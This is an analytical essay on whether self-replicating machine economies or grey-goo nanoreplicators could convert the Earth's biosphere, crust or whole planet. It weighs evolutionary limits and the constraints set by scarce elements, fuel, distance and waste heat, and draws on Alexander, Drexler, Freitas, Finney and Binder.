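# Could a Self-Replicating Machine Economy Convert the Whole Earth, and Would Evolution Stop It?

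## The question and where it came from

A self-replicating machine economy is a set of machines that together produce every machine in the set. Mines supply smelters, smelters supply factories, and the factories make more mines, smelters and factories, along with the power plants and robots that keep them running. Nobody has built one, but it could grow without human labour for as long as it had matter and energy. Since the 1980s, writers on future technology have worried that such a system might keep growing until it had turned the living world, or the Earth itself, into more machines.

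The usual reply draws on biology. Living things also copy themselves, and they all have to cope with parasites, predators and competitors. According to this reply, machines that copied themselves would acquire similar enemies, which would stop them. The reply combines several claims, and some could be true even if others are false.

### Steel and robots

In *Ascended Economy?*, a 2016 essay on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander imagines firms that replace their workers with robots, then their managers with software, then their shareholders with investment algorithms. Two of these firms form a very simple machine economy. One uses steel to make mining robots, which it sells for money, or for steel if the steel is cheap enough. The other uses mining robots to produce steel, which it sells on matching terms, so each firm is the other's customer. The pair could settle into a stable loop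 and "end up tiling the universe with steel and mining-robots", whether or not any human wanted either.

Alexander does not hold this view very firmly. The real economy is far more complicated than two firms, and he says he is nowhere near knowing whether a whole self-sustaining economy could form a closed loop like that, though he adds, "But I guess you only need one." He also gives a historical argument against it. The first companies have to sell to humans because there are no other buyers yet. The next layer sells to the first, and so on, so every firm directly or indirectly serves human demand, and there is no demand to fund a closed loop.

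That leaves accidents, and Alexander mentions two pricing algorithms that together pushed the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million. He also worries about long chains: if a hundred layers of firms separate a mine from any human buyer, and each layer serves the one below it slightly wrong, the hundredth could be very wrong. He says he doesn't think the future will look like this, and he expects superintelligent AI to overturn everything before such an economy has time to form.

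One of his readers, signing as Leonard, raised a more practical problem. Single sectors of an economy don't take off alone, because they run into bottlenecks, and as steel and robots got cheaper the profit in making more of them would shrink. The bottleneck half of this is about what engineers call closure, the share of its own parts, materials and energy that a machine economy can supply for itself. Alexander's two firms have complete closure only because he stipulates it. A real mining robot needs copper, bearings, lubricant, electronics and power, and a loop that makes 95% of its own parts can grow only as fast as it obtains the other 5% from outside. The profit half seems weaker to me as an obstacle than it first looks, since

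 falling profits put off investors who want their money back, and two firms that simply barter robots for steel have no such investors.

### Grey goo

Thirty years before Alexander's essay, the engineer Eric Drexler described the same kind of growth at the scale of bacteria in *Engines of Creation* (1986), his book on nanotechnology, which means building machines at the scale of molecules. Freitas (2000) quotes his warning at length in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*. Drexler warned that artificial "plants", with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the day, could crowd out real plants and fill the biosphere with foliage that nothing could eat, and that tough, omnivorous "bacteria" could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Nanotechnologists came to call this the grey goo problem,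 though Drexler noted that the replicators need not be grey or gooey.

Robert Freitas, then a research scientist at the firm Zyvex, preferred the term "global ecophagy", the eating of the living world, and specified more exactly what the machines would consume. The nanomachines that Drexler and others had sketched consist largely of carbon in diamond-like structures. Carbon is roughly a thousand times scarcer in the rocks of the crust than in living matter, and rock holds very little energy that a small machine could use. Living matter supplies both the carbon and the fuel, so Freitas focuses mainly on the surface biosphere rather than the planet beneath it. Only part of the biosphere would become machinery, because carbon makes up about 23% of it by weight. Most of the rest would end up as sludge.

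Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, reproduce a list from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology of what a machine that lived this way would need. It must be able to move through its surroundings. It also needs a shell that keeps out stray chemicals and ultraviolet light, a full set of blueprints with computers to read them, a metabolism that breaks down whatever it meets into simple feedstock, and a fabricator that turns the feedstock into parts. All of this has to fit into one tiny package. The Center concluded that nobody would make such a machine by accident, but that physics does not appear to rule out making one on purpose. Freitas had taken nearly the same view in 2000, except that he thought deliberate experiments in artificial life, perhaps using programs that evolve, might also produce one.

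Alexander himself noticed that a machine economy resembles self-replicating nanobots. When a reader objected that economic activity requires beings who can feel discomfort, he asked whether nanobots that ate the world to copy themselves would count as economic activity. Both systems mainly produce more of themselves, so their growth compounds.

But the differences are large. Alexander's units are mines and factories, which can copy themselves only as a complete set. Drexler's unit is one microscopic machine that copies itself unaided, and Freitas puts the smallest plausible version at about 70 million atoms. Alexander talks of running his economy for a few hundred years and Drexler of days, while Freitas's estimates range from about two hours, if heat and travel are no obstacle, to about twenty months, if the planet is to warm by only about 4°C. Alexander's machines use ore and destroy a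 forest by digging it up or paving it over, whereas the microscopic machines use the forest itself as raw material.

The size of the machines also affects how much opportunity evolution has, because each copy could contain an error. A population that starts from a single one-tonne robot needs about 30 doublings to reach a billion tonnes, at which point it contains a billion robots. A population that starts from one of Freitas's specks needs about 99 doublings to reach the same mass, and it then contains roughly 6 × 10²⁹ machines.

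### What selection needs

A replicator is anything that makes copies of itself from materials around it, whether a molecule, a cell, a program or a factory. Its doubling time is how long its population takes to double, and its feedstock is the matter it uses to build copies.

Replicators can have three kinds of enemy. A parasite uses another replicator's copying machinery or output without contributing to it. In Alexander's loop, that might be a robot whose design has got into the factory's order book, so that the factory keeps building it even though it never mines any ore. A predator takes other replicators apart for feedstock, and a robot would be a very rich source of steel for a machine that needs it. A competitor draws on the same feedstock, energy or space. Drexler's artificial plants compete with real plants in this way, and he wrote that goo might be "superior in an evolutionary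 sense" to the life it destroyed. The scenario therefore relied on evolutionary reasoning from the beginning, to argue that the machines could displace life. The reply is that something else might in turn be superior to the goo.

Natural selection requires heredity, variation and unequal reproduction. Heredity means that copies resemble the replicator that made them, including its quirks. Variation means that these quirks differ from one replicator to another, and reproduction is unequal when some quirks lead to more copies than others. Selection follows wherever all three conditions hold, whatever the replicators are made of.

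Suppose each factory passes a copy of its control program to its daughter factory, and an error in one copy deletes the step that builds inspection robots. The factory with that copy builds a daughter in eleven months, while the others take twelve. Its daughter inherits the error and builds just as fast, so factories without inspection robots eventually outnumber the rest. Ordinary damage doesn't spread this way. A robot with a bent arm works badly, but the factory builds new robots from the blueprint, so their arms are straight.

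The idea that machines might evolve is much older than nanotechnology. *The Next Evolution*, a chapter on the history of the idea, separates "evo-replicators", which evolve, from "standard-replicators", which only multiply and repair themselves. The machines in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) are evo-replicators, and are themselves parasites, living off humans who unwittingly help them develop. John W. Campbell's story *The Last Evolution* (1932) gives a more cheerful account of humans and machines evolving together. In fiction, evolution usually makes the machines more formidable. According to University of Toronto Magazine, Michael Crichton based his novel *Prey* (2002) on the grey goo idea and filled it with swarms of tiny evolving robots that infect people. People who expect evolution to save the Earth are counting on it to make the machines' enemies formidable as well.

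### The reply, in premises

Laid out in order, the reply goes like this:

1. A self-copying economy varies as it copies.
2. Selection on that variation yields parasites, predators and competitors.
3. These enemies bring growth to a stop before conversion is complete.

Parts of the argument appear in the comments under *Ascended Economy?*. A reader called keranih objected that robots wear out, forecasts of ore go wrong and orders don't match needs, so "the system will always wobble out of true eventually". keranih added that the parts would compete with one another, as they do in the biosphere. Another reader, Emile, answered that worn robots can be replaced, so the loop could run forever given a good energy source and no irreplaceable parts. Emile has the better argument about wear, because new robots don't inherit the wear of old ones, but keranih's point about competition still stands.

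Brian Slesinsky, in the same discussion, made the best short case for the second premise. A self-sufficient ecosystem is very hard to build, he wrote, while "viruses and parasites are much easier". A parasite is easier because it only has to make the host copy it, while the host economy needs nearly complete closure. Slesinsky added that species from isolated islands tend to do badly against arrivals from the mainland, which suggests that a simple, sheltered machine economy would be fragile. But he conceded that a space robot on Earth would be so out of place that the contest would resemble fish competing with coyotes. If machines live so differently from animals and microbes that neither can attack the other, any effective enemies will have to be other machines.

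People could also introduce variation, even if the machines copy themselves perfectly. In the passage that Freitas and Merkle reproduce, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology worries that "script kiddies", novices who release malicious software written by others, could release many modified versions of goo. The Center meant this as an extra danger, but it could also make the first premise true, and some of the modified versions might well attack the others.

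Luke the CIA stooge, a commenter under Alexander's essay, argued that humans would prey on a loop that escaped its owners. It would belong to nobody, so dozens of companies with equally good technology would join a "feeding frenzy" to seize it and put it to profitable use. This might work very well, but only while humans still own comparable machines.

A different version of the argument doesn't need the first two premises, because the competitors, living cells, already exist. In *grey goo is unlikely*, the blogger bhauth (2023) argues that each claimed advantage of nanobots over cells either wouldn't work chemically or is something cells already do. The post judges nanobots by whether they could compete with life, and argues, for example, that a vacuum-filled nanobot would use too much energy to compete with normal biological processes. A lack of iron often limits the growth of algae and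 bacteria, which need only a little of it, so a microbe-sized machine made mostly of iron would grow far more slowly still.

One reader replied that biology may well be the fastest self-copier, but that other machinery would still be useful for jobs cells do badly, such as working in space. The argument also gives little reason to worry less about Alexander's factories, because several of bhauth's objections apply only to very small machines. Tiny devices can't keep one part hot enough to melt metal while the rest stays cool, and ordinary electric motors work better when they are bigger, but neither is a problem for a steelworks.

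### Three ways out for the machines

Copying could be nearly exact. Drexler had moved toward this view by 2004, when he and Chris Phoenix wrote that nanotechnology-based factories need not be able to "undergo incremental mutation". Freitas and Merkle likewise list immutability among the features that a designer could use to make molecular manufacturing safe. All of them were arguing for safety, and for factories that don't move around copying themselves. But a design that can't mutate would be just as useful to someone building a replicator meant to spread. If no error ever passes to a copy, selection has nothing to act on, so the replicator shouldn't evolve into something more dangerous, but it also shouldn't produce parasites or split into rival strains.

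Enemies could also come too late. If the machines grow by doubling, half of the conversion happens in the last doubling. An enemy that first appears when the machines have used a thousandth of their feedstock has only about ten of their doublings left to catch up. A newcomer may also meet little resistance from existing enemies. When a reader asked about mirror life, hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of the ordinary ones, bhauth was not very worried and answered that it would be no more capable or efficient than ordinary life, just "maybe harder for immune systems to deal with". But an organism can spread at its neighbours' expense without being more efficient than they are, if their diseases can't infect it.

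Finally, enemies could do everything the reply expects of them and still leave the total unchanged. A reader called MugaSofer raised this almost in passing, in answer to keranih. If errors creep in and one sector of mining robots stops mining properly, it will die out and "be mined for steel when another sector expands" into the empty area. MugaSofer offered this as the feedback that keeps a machine economy healthy, because evolution removes the bad robots and their steel goes into better ones.

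### One lineage and the total

MugaSofer's example depends on the difference between a limit on a lineage, which restricts one line of replicators though others may replace it, and a limit on the total, which restricts the combined mass of all lineages. If *m*₁, *m*₂ and so on are the masses of the separate lineages, and *M* is their sum, an enemy can drive *m*₁ to zero while *M* keeps rising.

Suppose two lines of mining machines dig the same ore. Line A weighs 1,000 tonnes and doubles every year. Line B, a variant, starts at one tonne and doubles every six months. After ten years each weighs about a million tonnes. A year later B weighs twice as much as A, and B takes most of the remaining ore before it runs short. Someone who tracked only A would correctly report that a competitor had stopped its growth, but the ore would still run out sooner than it would have without B.

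Predators are harder to judge. A predator that breaks up A's machines and builds its own from the steel will waste some material and energy, so it could slow the whole process down. But a later machine may be able to use the scrap, and the predator's own mass counts towards *M*. Luke's corporate raiders are similar. They end the runaway loop as a lineage, but whether they reduce the total depends on what they do with the robots afterwards.

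Parasites seem most likely to limit total growth, because a machine that occupies factory time and mines nothing slows the whole system. Enough of them would stop growth everywhere. But they might instead ruin the factories in one district while parasite-free factories spread in the next, which would again limit little more than one lineage.

The third premise therefore holds only if the enemies do more than beat the first machines. They must permanently lower the rate at which all machines, including the enemies themselves, turn feedstock into more machines, because a temporary drop would only delay conversion.

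## What converting the Earth would take in matter and heat

The best-known calculation about self-copying machines comes from Drexler's *Engines of Creation*. Drexler imagines a replicator floating in a bottle of chemicals. Freitas and Merkle reproduce the design, which has a billion atoms and handles a million atoms a second, so it copies itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. Because the copies also build copies, there would be more than 68 billion machines after ten hours, whereas the first machine working alone would make only 36. The machines would weigh a ton in less than a day and more than the Earth in less than two days.

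Drexler's arithmetic is correct. A replicator made of a billion carbon atoms would weigh about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kg, and the Earth weighs 6 × 10²⁴ kg. Growing from the first mass to the second takes about 138 doublings, or 38 hours at 1,000 seconds each. Drexler knew that the bottle of chemicals would run out long before then. He wanted to show how fast repeated doubling is, and for that he needed only a fixed doubling time. His calculation leaves out fuel, shortages of particular elements, the distance to fresh feedstock, and the heat that building gives off.

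### Four targets

"Converting the Earth" could mean converting the living biomass, which grey goo consumes, or the sunlit surface, the thin layer of land where machines can run on daylight. It could also mean converting the crust, which a mining economy like Alexander's would dig up, or the whole planet down to the core.

Estimates of the Earth's biomass have fallen since Freitas wrote in 2000. He used 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kg of carbon, which at 23% carbon by weight makes about 5 × 10¹⁵ kg of living matter, including water. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) is a census of every kingdom of life. BioNumbers, a Harvard database of biological measurements, gives the census total as about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, half of Freitas's figure. At 23% carbon, that makes about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ kg of living matter, most of it plants. According to the magazine Ensia, the census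 team has since suggested that 500 billion tonnes of carbon may be closer. The census total is unlikely to be far too high, because *The global distribution and drivers of wood density* separately estimates that living trees alone contain 374 billion tonnes of carbon.

| Target | Mass | Main elements by weight |
|---|---|---|
| Living biomass | 5 × 10¹⁵ kg (Freitas); about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ kg (from the carbon count of Bar-On and colleagues) | Oxygen 61%, carbon 23%, hydrogen 10%, taking the human body as typical |
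| Sunlit surface (top centimetre of land) | About 5 × 10¹⁵ kg | Roughly as for the crust |
| Crust | About 3 × 10²² kg | Oxygen 47%, silicon 28%, aluminium 8% |
| Whole planet | 6 × 10²⁴ kg | Iron about 32%, oxygen 30%, silicon 16%, magnesium 15% |

The crust outweighs the biomass about six million times, and the planet outweighs the crust about two hundred times. These gaps add little time in Drexler's arithmetic, where going from the biosphere to the whole planet takes only 30 doublings, or about eight hours. They matter a great deal when something other than copying speed limits the rate of conversion.

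### Scarce elements

Freitas compared the elemental composition of published nanomachine designs, which use eight elements, with that of the matter available to such machines. If a machine needs a larger share of some element than its feedstock contains, it has to process extra feedstock for every copy. The element that is scarcest relative to the machine's needs limits how fast it can replicate.

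Sulphur would slow copying the most. It makes up between 3.65% and 7.98% of the designs but only about 0.2% of living matter and 0.05% of the crust. Dividing its share of the designs by its share of living matter gives a slowdown of 19 to 41 times, so a machine that could otherwise copy itself in 100 seconds might need more than an hour. Fluorine could slow copying by up to 26 times, nitrogen by up to 19 and phosphorus by up to 13, although Freitas thinks a sensible choice of design would avoid most of these delays. He also calls the designs primitive, and a designer who wanted the machines to spread fast would presumably remove the sulphur first.

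Freitas treats scarcity as a delay, but it can also limit the total mass of machines. If biomass were the only source of sulphur, machines containing 3.65% sulphur would use up the supply once their total mass reached about 5% of the original biomass. Soil and rock could supply more, with extra hauling. Even a firm limit would apply only to one lineage, because a variant that needed less sulphur could keep replicating after the first design had to stop.

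### Fuel

Freitas estimated that rock holds little usable energy. Natural radioactivity in the crust releases at most about 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ watts per cubic metre, while nanomachine designs need between 10⁵ and 10⁹ watts per cubic metre. The Earth's internal heat reaches the surface at only 0.05 watts per square metre. Some bacteria live by oxidising iron in minerals, but this yields 0.75 MJ/kg, compared with 16 MJ/kg for burning glucose, and most rock is already oxidised.

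This is a serious obstacle for a speck that has to depend on the rock it sits on, but much less serious for a machine economy, which can generate power in one place and use it in another. In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) estimate that the oceans hold about 1.6 × 10³¹ joules in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that could fuel fusion reactors. That is more than twenty million times the energy in all the coal, oil, gas and uranium they count. If the reactors were built and each kilogram of finished machinery took 100 MJ, a figure discussed below, the deuterium would supply enough energy to convert the crust about five times over, but less than 3% of the energy needed to convert the whole planet.

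Machines could use living matter as fuel as well as raw material. Land carries about 10 kg of it per square metre, and each kilogram holds roughly 10 MJ of recoverable energy, so a square metre holds about as much energy as ten days of good sunshine. Machines working quickly would have to burn what they took in. The atmosphere has enough oxygen for this, since burning the whole biosphere would use only about 0.5% of it. But diamond-like machines hold more chemical energy than the matter they are made from, and Freitas doubts that the biosphere contains enough energy to turn all of its own carbon into machinery.

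Slower machines could run on sunlight, but the planet's area would limit how much power they could collect. Freitas considers "gray lichens", machines made of silicon, aluminium and iron that spread over bare rock. If they covered all the land and captured 30% of the light for eight hours a day, they would have about 6 × 10¹⁵ watts. At 100 MJ/kg, that is enough to build 60,000 tonnes of machines a second. After 2.6 years, the machines would weigh as much as Freitas's estimate for the biosphere and would have used up the top centimetre of the continents. The rate couldn't rise further because all the land would already be in use, so converting the whole crust would take about 16 million years.

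Airborne machines run into the same problem sooner. Once they are thick enough in the air to intercept all the sunlight, each new machine shades an old one, and the population stops doubling and instead grows by a constant amount each day. Freitas calls this the "opacity brake". It limits the total growth rate however many lineages the machines belong to, because a new machine can only get light that another would have used.

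### Distance

A replicator also has to reach its feedstock. Freitas assumes that specks drift at about 10 metres a second, the average wind speed, and uses the distance between release points to estimate how long they would take to cover the globe. From a single point, they would take about a month. Releasing them from *N* evenly spaced points divides that time by the square root of *N*, so 10,000 points would cut it to six hours and a million to 40 minutes.

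Distance, then, is barely an obstacle for goo that somebody releases on purpose. An accidental release, though, would start in one place. Machines in the middle of the patch would soon run out of material and only those at the edge would keep copying themselves, so the patch would grow much more slowly than if every machine kept copying. Freitas makes the same point about growth at a perimeter but doesn't give a figure. Factories can't drift on the wind, but they can ship their copies by sea.

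### Waste heat

Freitas's tightest limit is heat, which applies to every machine, whatever it is made of. Most of the energy used to build a machine ends up as heat, and the planet can lose heat only by radiating it into space. The heat limit is the fastest rate of conversion that doesn't warm the surface past a chosen temperature.

Freitas derives it by balancing heat in against heat out. Sunlight delivers a power *P*ₛ of 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts, and he assumes that the surface absorbs all of it. Machines that release an amount of heat *E* over a time *t* add *E*/*t*. A surface at absolute temperature *T* radiates *εσT*⁴ per square metre, where *σ* is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, and *ε* measures how well the surface radiates. A perfect radiator has an *ε* of 1, and Freitas uses 0.97, the value for carbon black. The Earth has an area of 4π*R*², so the temperature holds steady when

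*E*/*t* + *P*ₛ = 4π*R*²*εσT*⁴

and solving for the time gives

*t* = *E* / (4π*R*²*εσT*⁴ − *P*ₛ) ≈ *E* / (2.8 × 10⁷ *T*⁴ − 1.75 × 10¹⁷).

With no machines, the surface temperature given by the equation is 281 K, or 8°C. At 285 K, four degrees warmer, machines could release about 10¹⁶ watts of waste heat, which is about 500 times the power humanity uses now.

For *E*, the energy needed to build a kilogram of machinery, Freitas uses Drexler's estimate of 100 MJ/kg for carbon chemistry in designs where saving energy isn't a priority. For 5 × 10¹⁵ kg, this gives 5 × 10²³ joules and a time of 5 × 10⁷ seconds, which is where he gets his figure of 20 months for converting the biosphere while warming the Earth by about 4°C. Letting the surface reach 300 K cuts the time to about four months, and letting it reach 373 K, where water boils, cuts it to around two weeks.

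These times are for the last doubling only. Until the machines reach the heat limit, they can double as fast as their design allows. After that, their power is fixed, so they add the same number of kilograms each second and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. Together, the doublings after the limit take about twice as long as the last one. In Freitas's example, machines that copy themselves in 100 seconds hit the 300 K limit when they weigh 5 × 10¹⁰ kg in total, or 0.001% of the biomass. The remaining 17 or so doublings take about seven months. By the same rule, the 20-month case should take about three years.

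Other adjustments shorten the 20-month estimate. Drexler's figure is 100 MJ per kilogram of finished product, but Freitas's times correspond to 100 MJ per kilogram of living matter, most of which he expects to end up as sludge. Counting only the machinery built in the last doubling reduces the heat almost ninefold and the time to a little over two months. Perhaps Freitas meant the larger figure to cover breaking down the sludge. The newer biomass count would further halve the time. The 20 months is best read as a rough order-of-magnitude estimate.

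Burning the whole biosphere would release about 10²³ joules. Freitas calculates that the oceans and land could absorb this heat while warming by about a hundredth of a degree. But the machines would be on leaves and wood, surrounded by air, which conducts heat badly. If the heat stayed in the machines and the matter they were consuming, it would raise their temperature by about 5,000 K. An economy with pumps and cooling pipes could move more of this heat into the sea. That would only help with a target as small as the biosphere, because converting the crust would release more heat than any ocean could absorb.

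The heat limit applies to the total heat from all the machines, including the heat a predator gives off when it rebuilds its prey. If heat already sets the pace, rebuilding a kilogram delays the conversion of fresh material. Predators that rebuilt each kilogram once, using as much energy as the original conversion, would make the whole process take about twice as long but wouldn't stop it.

### Finney's objections

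In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, a mailing list post, the programmer Hal Finney (2000) welcomed Freitas's numbers but doubted how he used them. He called the 20-month scenario absurd because it takes that long only if the goo limits warming to 4°C to avoid detection, and people would notice the loss of New York at any temperature. Goo that wasn't designed to avoid detection could run hotter and finish sooner.

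Finney's second objection is stronger. Drexler's 100 MJ/kg applies to machines whose designers didn't try to save energy, but anyone designing goo to avoid detection would have good reason to save it. Finney pointed out that at 10 MJ/kg, the seven-month case shrinks to about three weeks. He added that plants use only 38 MJ/kg by Freitas's own account, so 100 MJ/kg would make nanotechnology less efficient than plants. At the 0.1 MJ/kg that Drexler thinks possible in theory, Finney expected the whole process to take minutes.

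Those last two points are less reliable. The figure for plants is per kilogram of carbon and is close to the energy stored in glucose per kilogram of carbon, so it seems to measure the energy inside the plant rather than the heat given off in growing it. The 76 seconds that Finney quotes for converting the biosphere come from a calculation in which Freitas ignored heat and assumed that a machine could copy itself in one second. With heat included, at 0.1 MJ/kg and 300 K, the last doubling alone takes nearly three hours.

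Robert Bradbury, who had commented on drafts of the paper and prepared its web version, replied the same night in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000). He agreed that 20 months made little sense as a plan of attack. "The point of the paper is to define limits," he wrote. But he didn't accept that machines could be both energy-efficient and fast. Cells mostly let molecules drift to where they are needed, which is slow but produces little heat, whereas a machine that grew faster than living things would have to push its molecules around. Chemistry that wastes almost no energy is also slow, because it has to proceed in nearly reversible steps. He knew of no evidence that anything could avoid this trade-off, and he expected early nanotechnology to be less efficient than biology, which has had billions of years to improve.

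Bradbury may well be right about the trade-off, but it doesn't support the 20-month figure, because the heat limit makes fast copying of little use. At 1 MJ/kg and 285 K, Freitas's table allows about six days for the last doubling, so a low-energy machine that took a whole day to copy itself would still have to wait for the planet to cool. It would start more slowly than a machine that used more energy, but finish much sooner. The timescale therefore depends on how little energy a slow replicator could use, and neither man had a measurement of that.

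They also disagreed about whether an early warning would help. Finney said detecting goo is a different problem from stopping it, and Bradbury thought the goo's heat would at least make it hard to hide.

### The whole planet

Freitas's equation also works for bigger targets, with a bigger *E*. He focused on 373 K because living feedstock boils above that temperature. At 373 K, his formula allows about 3.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of waste heat. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate a "Kelvin limit" of about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ watts for the same temperature, assuming the planet reflects 30% of its sunlight. The two results are close, considering how differently the models treat sunlight.

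At 100 MJ/kg, converting the Earth's 6 × 10²⁴ kg takes 6 × 10³² joules. With the surface at 373 K, this heat would take about 50 million years to escape. At 1 MJ/kg, it would take about half a million years. One megajoule per kilogram is very little for this work, since it would only heat silica by about 1,200°C, without making anything out of it. The crust alone would take about 260,000 years at 100 MJ/kg and 2,600 years at 1 MJ/kg.

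A growing machine economy would reach the heat limit much sooner than that. Nachtrieb and Smith put humanity's current energy use at 633 exajoules a year. If that grew at 15% a year, the recent growth rate of AI's power demand, it would reach the Kelvin limit in 67 years, according to a passage quoted in *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about their paper. The post adds that the Earth would become uninhabitable for people long before the surface got that hot. An economy growing at this rate would reach the limit in less than a century, but converting the whole planet would then take hundreds of thousands or millions of years of work at a constant rate.

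Machines that don't depend on living feedstock could tolerate higher temperatures. At 1,000 K the surface would radiate about 75 times as much waste heat as it does at 373 K, which would cut the time from 50 million years to about 700,000. Solid machinery could not survive the temperatures needed to finish in Drexler's two days.

The other option is to take the planet apart and build elsewhere. Pulling all of the Earth's matter apart against its own gravity takes about 2.5 × 10³² joules. The formula for a ball of uniform density, 3*GM*²/5*R*, gives 2.2 × 10³², and the actual figure is higher because the Earth has a dense core. This is about 42 MJ per kilogram, less than half of what Drexler's chemistry would need to turn a kilogram of the Earth into machinery. The Sun gives off that much energy in about a week, but the Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output,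 so collecting the same energy from all the sunlight that falls on the Earth would take about 45 million years.

So dismantling the Earth in any reasonable time requires power from space and very efficient launchers. If the launchers lost 10% of their energy as heat at the surface, and the surface stayed at 373 K, getting rid of that heat would take about two million years.

In their 2013 paper *Eternity in Six Hours*, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg imagine machines that mine Mercury and launch the material into orbit around the Sun as solar collectors. Each batch of collectors powers the mining of the next. If every round takes five years, the machines would dismantle Mercury in 31 years, with most of its mass leaving in the last four. Doubling continues almost to the end, as it does in Drexler's bottle, because every new collector adds power without shading its neighbours and radiates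 its own heat straight into space. Mercury is also easier to dismantle because its gravity is weaker. Lifting a kilogram off its surface takes about 9 MJ, against 63 MJ on Earth. The five-year cycle is an assumption about unbuilt machinery, and a longer cycle would lengthen the schedule to match. But machines in orbit would still avoid the limit behind the 50 million years for the Earth, which comes from doing all the work on one small, warm sphere.

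A complete shell of collectors at Mercury's distance from the Sun would also leave the Earth in the dark. If its builders had a reason to keep the Earth lit, they could leave a narrow band open and lose less than a ten-thousandth of the light they would otherwise catch.

### Regrowth

Destroying the biosphere would take far less than converting the whole planet. Plants would replace some of the biomass that machines removed, so Freitas estimated how fast machines would have to remove it to outpace regrowth. His low estimate is based on the net carbon that forests and oceans absorb, equivalent to about 2 × 10¹³ kg of new biomass a year. His high estimate is everything that plants and algae add in a year, about 5 × 10¹⁴ kg. For a biosphere of 5 × 10¹⁵ kg, these rates are 0.4% and 10% a year. They would be about twice as large a share of the smaller biosphere in the 2018 census.

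None of this comes near the heat limit. Suppose machines removed 20% of Freitas's original biomass every year and, unrealistically, plants kept growing at their full rate until the end. All the biomass would be gone in ten years. Even at 100 MJ per kilogram removed, the waste heat would warm the surface by only a little over 1°C.

Machines could deprive living things of sunlight without consuming them. A mining economy could cover farmland and forest with solar panels. Freitas's floating dust, with particles about a micron in radius, would block the sunlight with a total mass of 1.4 × 10¹² kg, less than a thousandth of the mass of the living matter that depends on that light.

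Even if enemies kept the machines from ever converting the whole crust, they might therefore fail to save any living thing. To save the biosphere, they would have to keep all the machines, including themselves, from collectively removing biomass faster than plants can replace it. They would also have to leave the plants enough light to regrow.

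## How fast a machine economy could copy itself

Drexler assumed that his replicator copies itself in 1,000 seconds, and Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that each round of mining on Mercury takes five years. An economy of mines and factories allows a better estimate, because economists can calculate a doubling time from what existing industries use and produce. The mathematician John von Neumann published the basic model in 1937. He treated an economy as a set of processes that use up some goods to make others, and looked for the mix of processes that lets all goods increase together as fast as possible.

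### Two sectors

To see how fast Alexander's loop of steel and mining robots could grow, suppose one robot can produce 4 tonnes of steel a year by mining, and a new robot takes 2 tonnes of steel and half a robot-year to assemble. If 50 out of 100 robots mine, they produce 200 tonnes of steel in a year, which is exactly enough for the 100 new robots the other 50 can assemble in that time. The number of robots therefore doubles in a year if the new ones start work at the end of it. If each new robot starts as soon as it is finished, it helps to make the next ones, and doubling takes about eight months.

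The split between the two jobs strongly affects how many robots get built. With 80 robots in the mines, the 20 assemblers can finish only 40 robots a year, and 240 tonnes of steel go unused. With 20 in the mines, there is steel for only 40 robots, and most of the assemblers are idle.

The same answer comes from an equation, which is the form that works for larger economies. Let *s* be the tonnes of steel made each year, *r* the robots built each year and *g* the growth rate. All the steel goes into robots, so *s* = 2*r*. The loop needs *s*/4 robots in the mines and *r*/2 on assembly, and to grow at the rate *g* it has to add *g* times that number every year:

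*r* = *g*(*s*/4 + *r*/2)

Substituting 2*r* for *s* gives *r* = *gr*, so *g* is 1, or 100% a year. If a tenth of the robots wear out each year, some of the new robots only replace them, and *g* falls to 0.9. Theft of steel from the loop would lower *g* further.

A simpler calculation gives the same result. Building a robot takes half a robot-year of mining and half a robot-year of assembly, so a robot needs one year to do as much work as went into making it. The growth rate, before subtracting wear, is 1 divided by that time.

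### From two sectors to 398

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) estimates how fast an industrial economy could grow without human workers. Its author, Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, combined von Neumann's method with input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry. The economist Wassily Leontief began compiling this data in the 1930s. According to Binder, the US government still does so by surveying businesses every five years, but the results take so long to assemble that the newest tables cover 2017.

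Write *x* for the list of every industry's yearly output. A table *A* gives the materials and services that industries use up for each dollar of output, *D* gives what they need to replace worn-out equipment, and *K* gives the machines and buildings they have to own. If nobody consumes anything and the economy grows at the rate *g*, then

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*

Every industry can produce a positive output at only one value of the growth rate *g*, which is the fastest the economy can sustain. The doubling time is 0.69 divided by *g*.

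The full calculation is in Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* (2026). It covers 398 sectors, uses government figures for the equipment each sector owns and how quickly it wears out, and includes public capital such as roads and water systems. Binder assumes that robots and AI can do every job, that each industry otherwise keeps its present methods, and that there is no foreign trade. Without trade, the economy has to make everything the United States now imports, using American methods.

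He first assumes free labour and full reinvestment. At the hours American plants work now, the economy would double in 1.1 years. If every plant ran nonstop, it would double in half a year. He then adds the omitted costs one at a time.

| Doubling time in years, from Binder's growth rates | Current hours | Round the clock, with normal stops | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
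| Adding the cost of robots and computers | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Adding dearer mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Adding delays in delivery and construction | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Adding consumption by people | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Binder expects a robot economy to operate somewhere between the middle and right-hand columns, since robots could maintain machines faster than people do but furnaces would still have to cool. The bottom row is for an economy that still supplies people. Alexander's loop has nobody to supply, so the row above, with a doubling time of nine to fourteen months, is a better guide to it.

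Labour costs make little difference to the doubling time. A humanoid robot working around the clock would do about $260,000 worth of work a year at a human wage of $30 an hour, so one that cost $30,000 to build would pay for itself in six weeks. Even if robots and computing cost ten times what Binder assumes, the economy would double in 2.1 years at current hours. The result also doesn't depend much on American data. A coarser calculation for other rich countries gives an average doubling time of 1.3 years, with 1.8 years for Germany and about one year for France.

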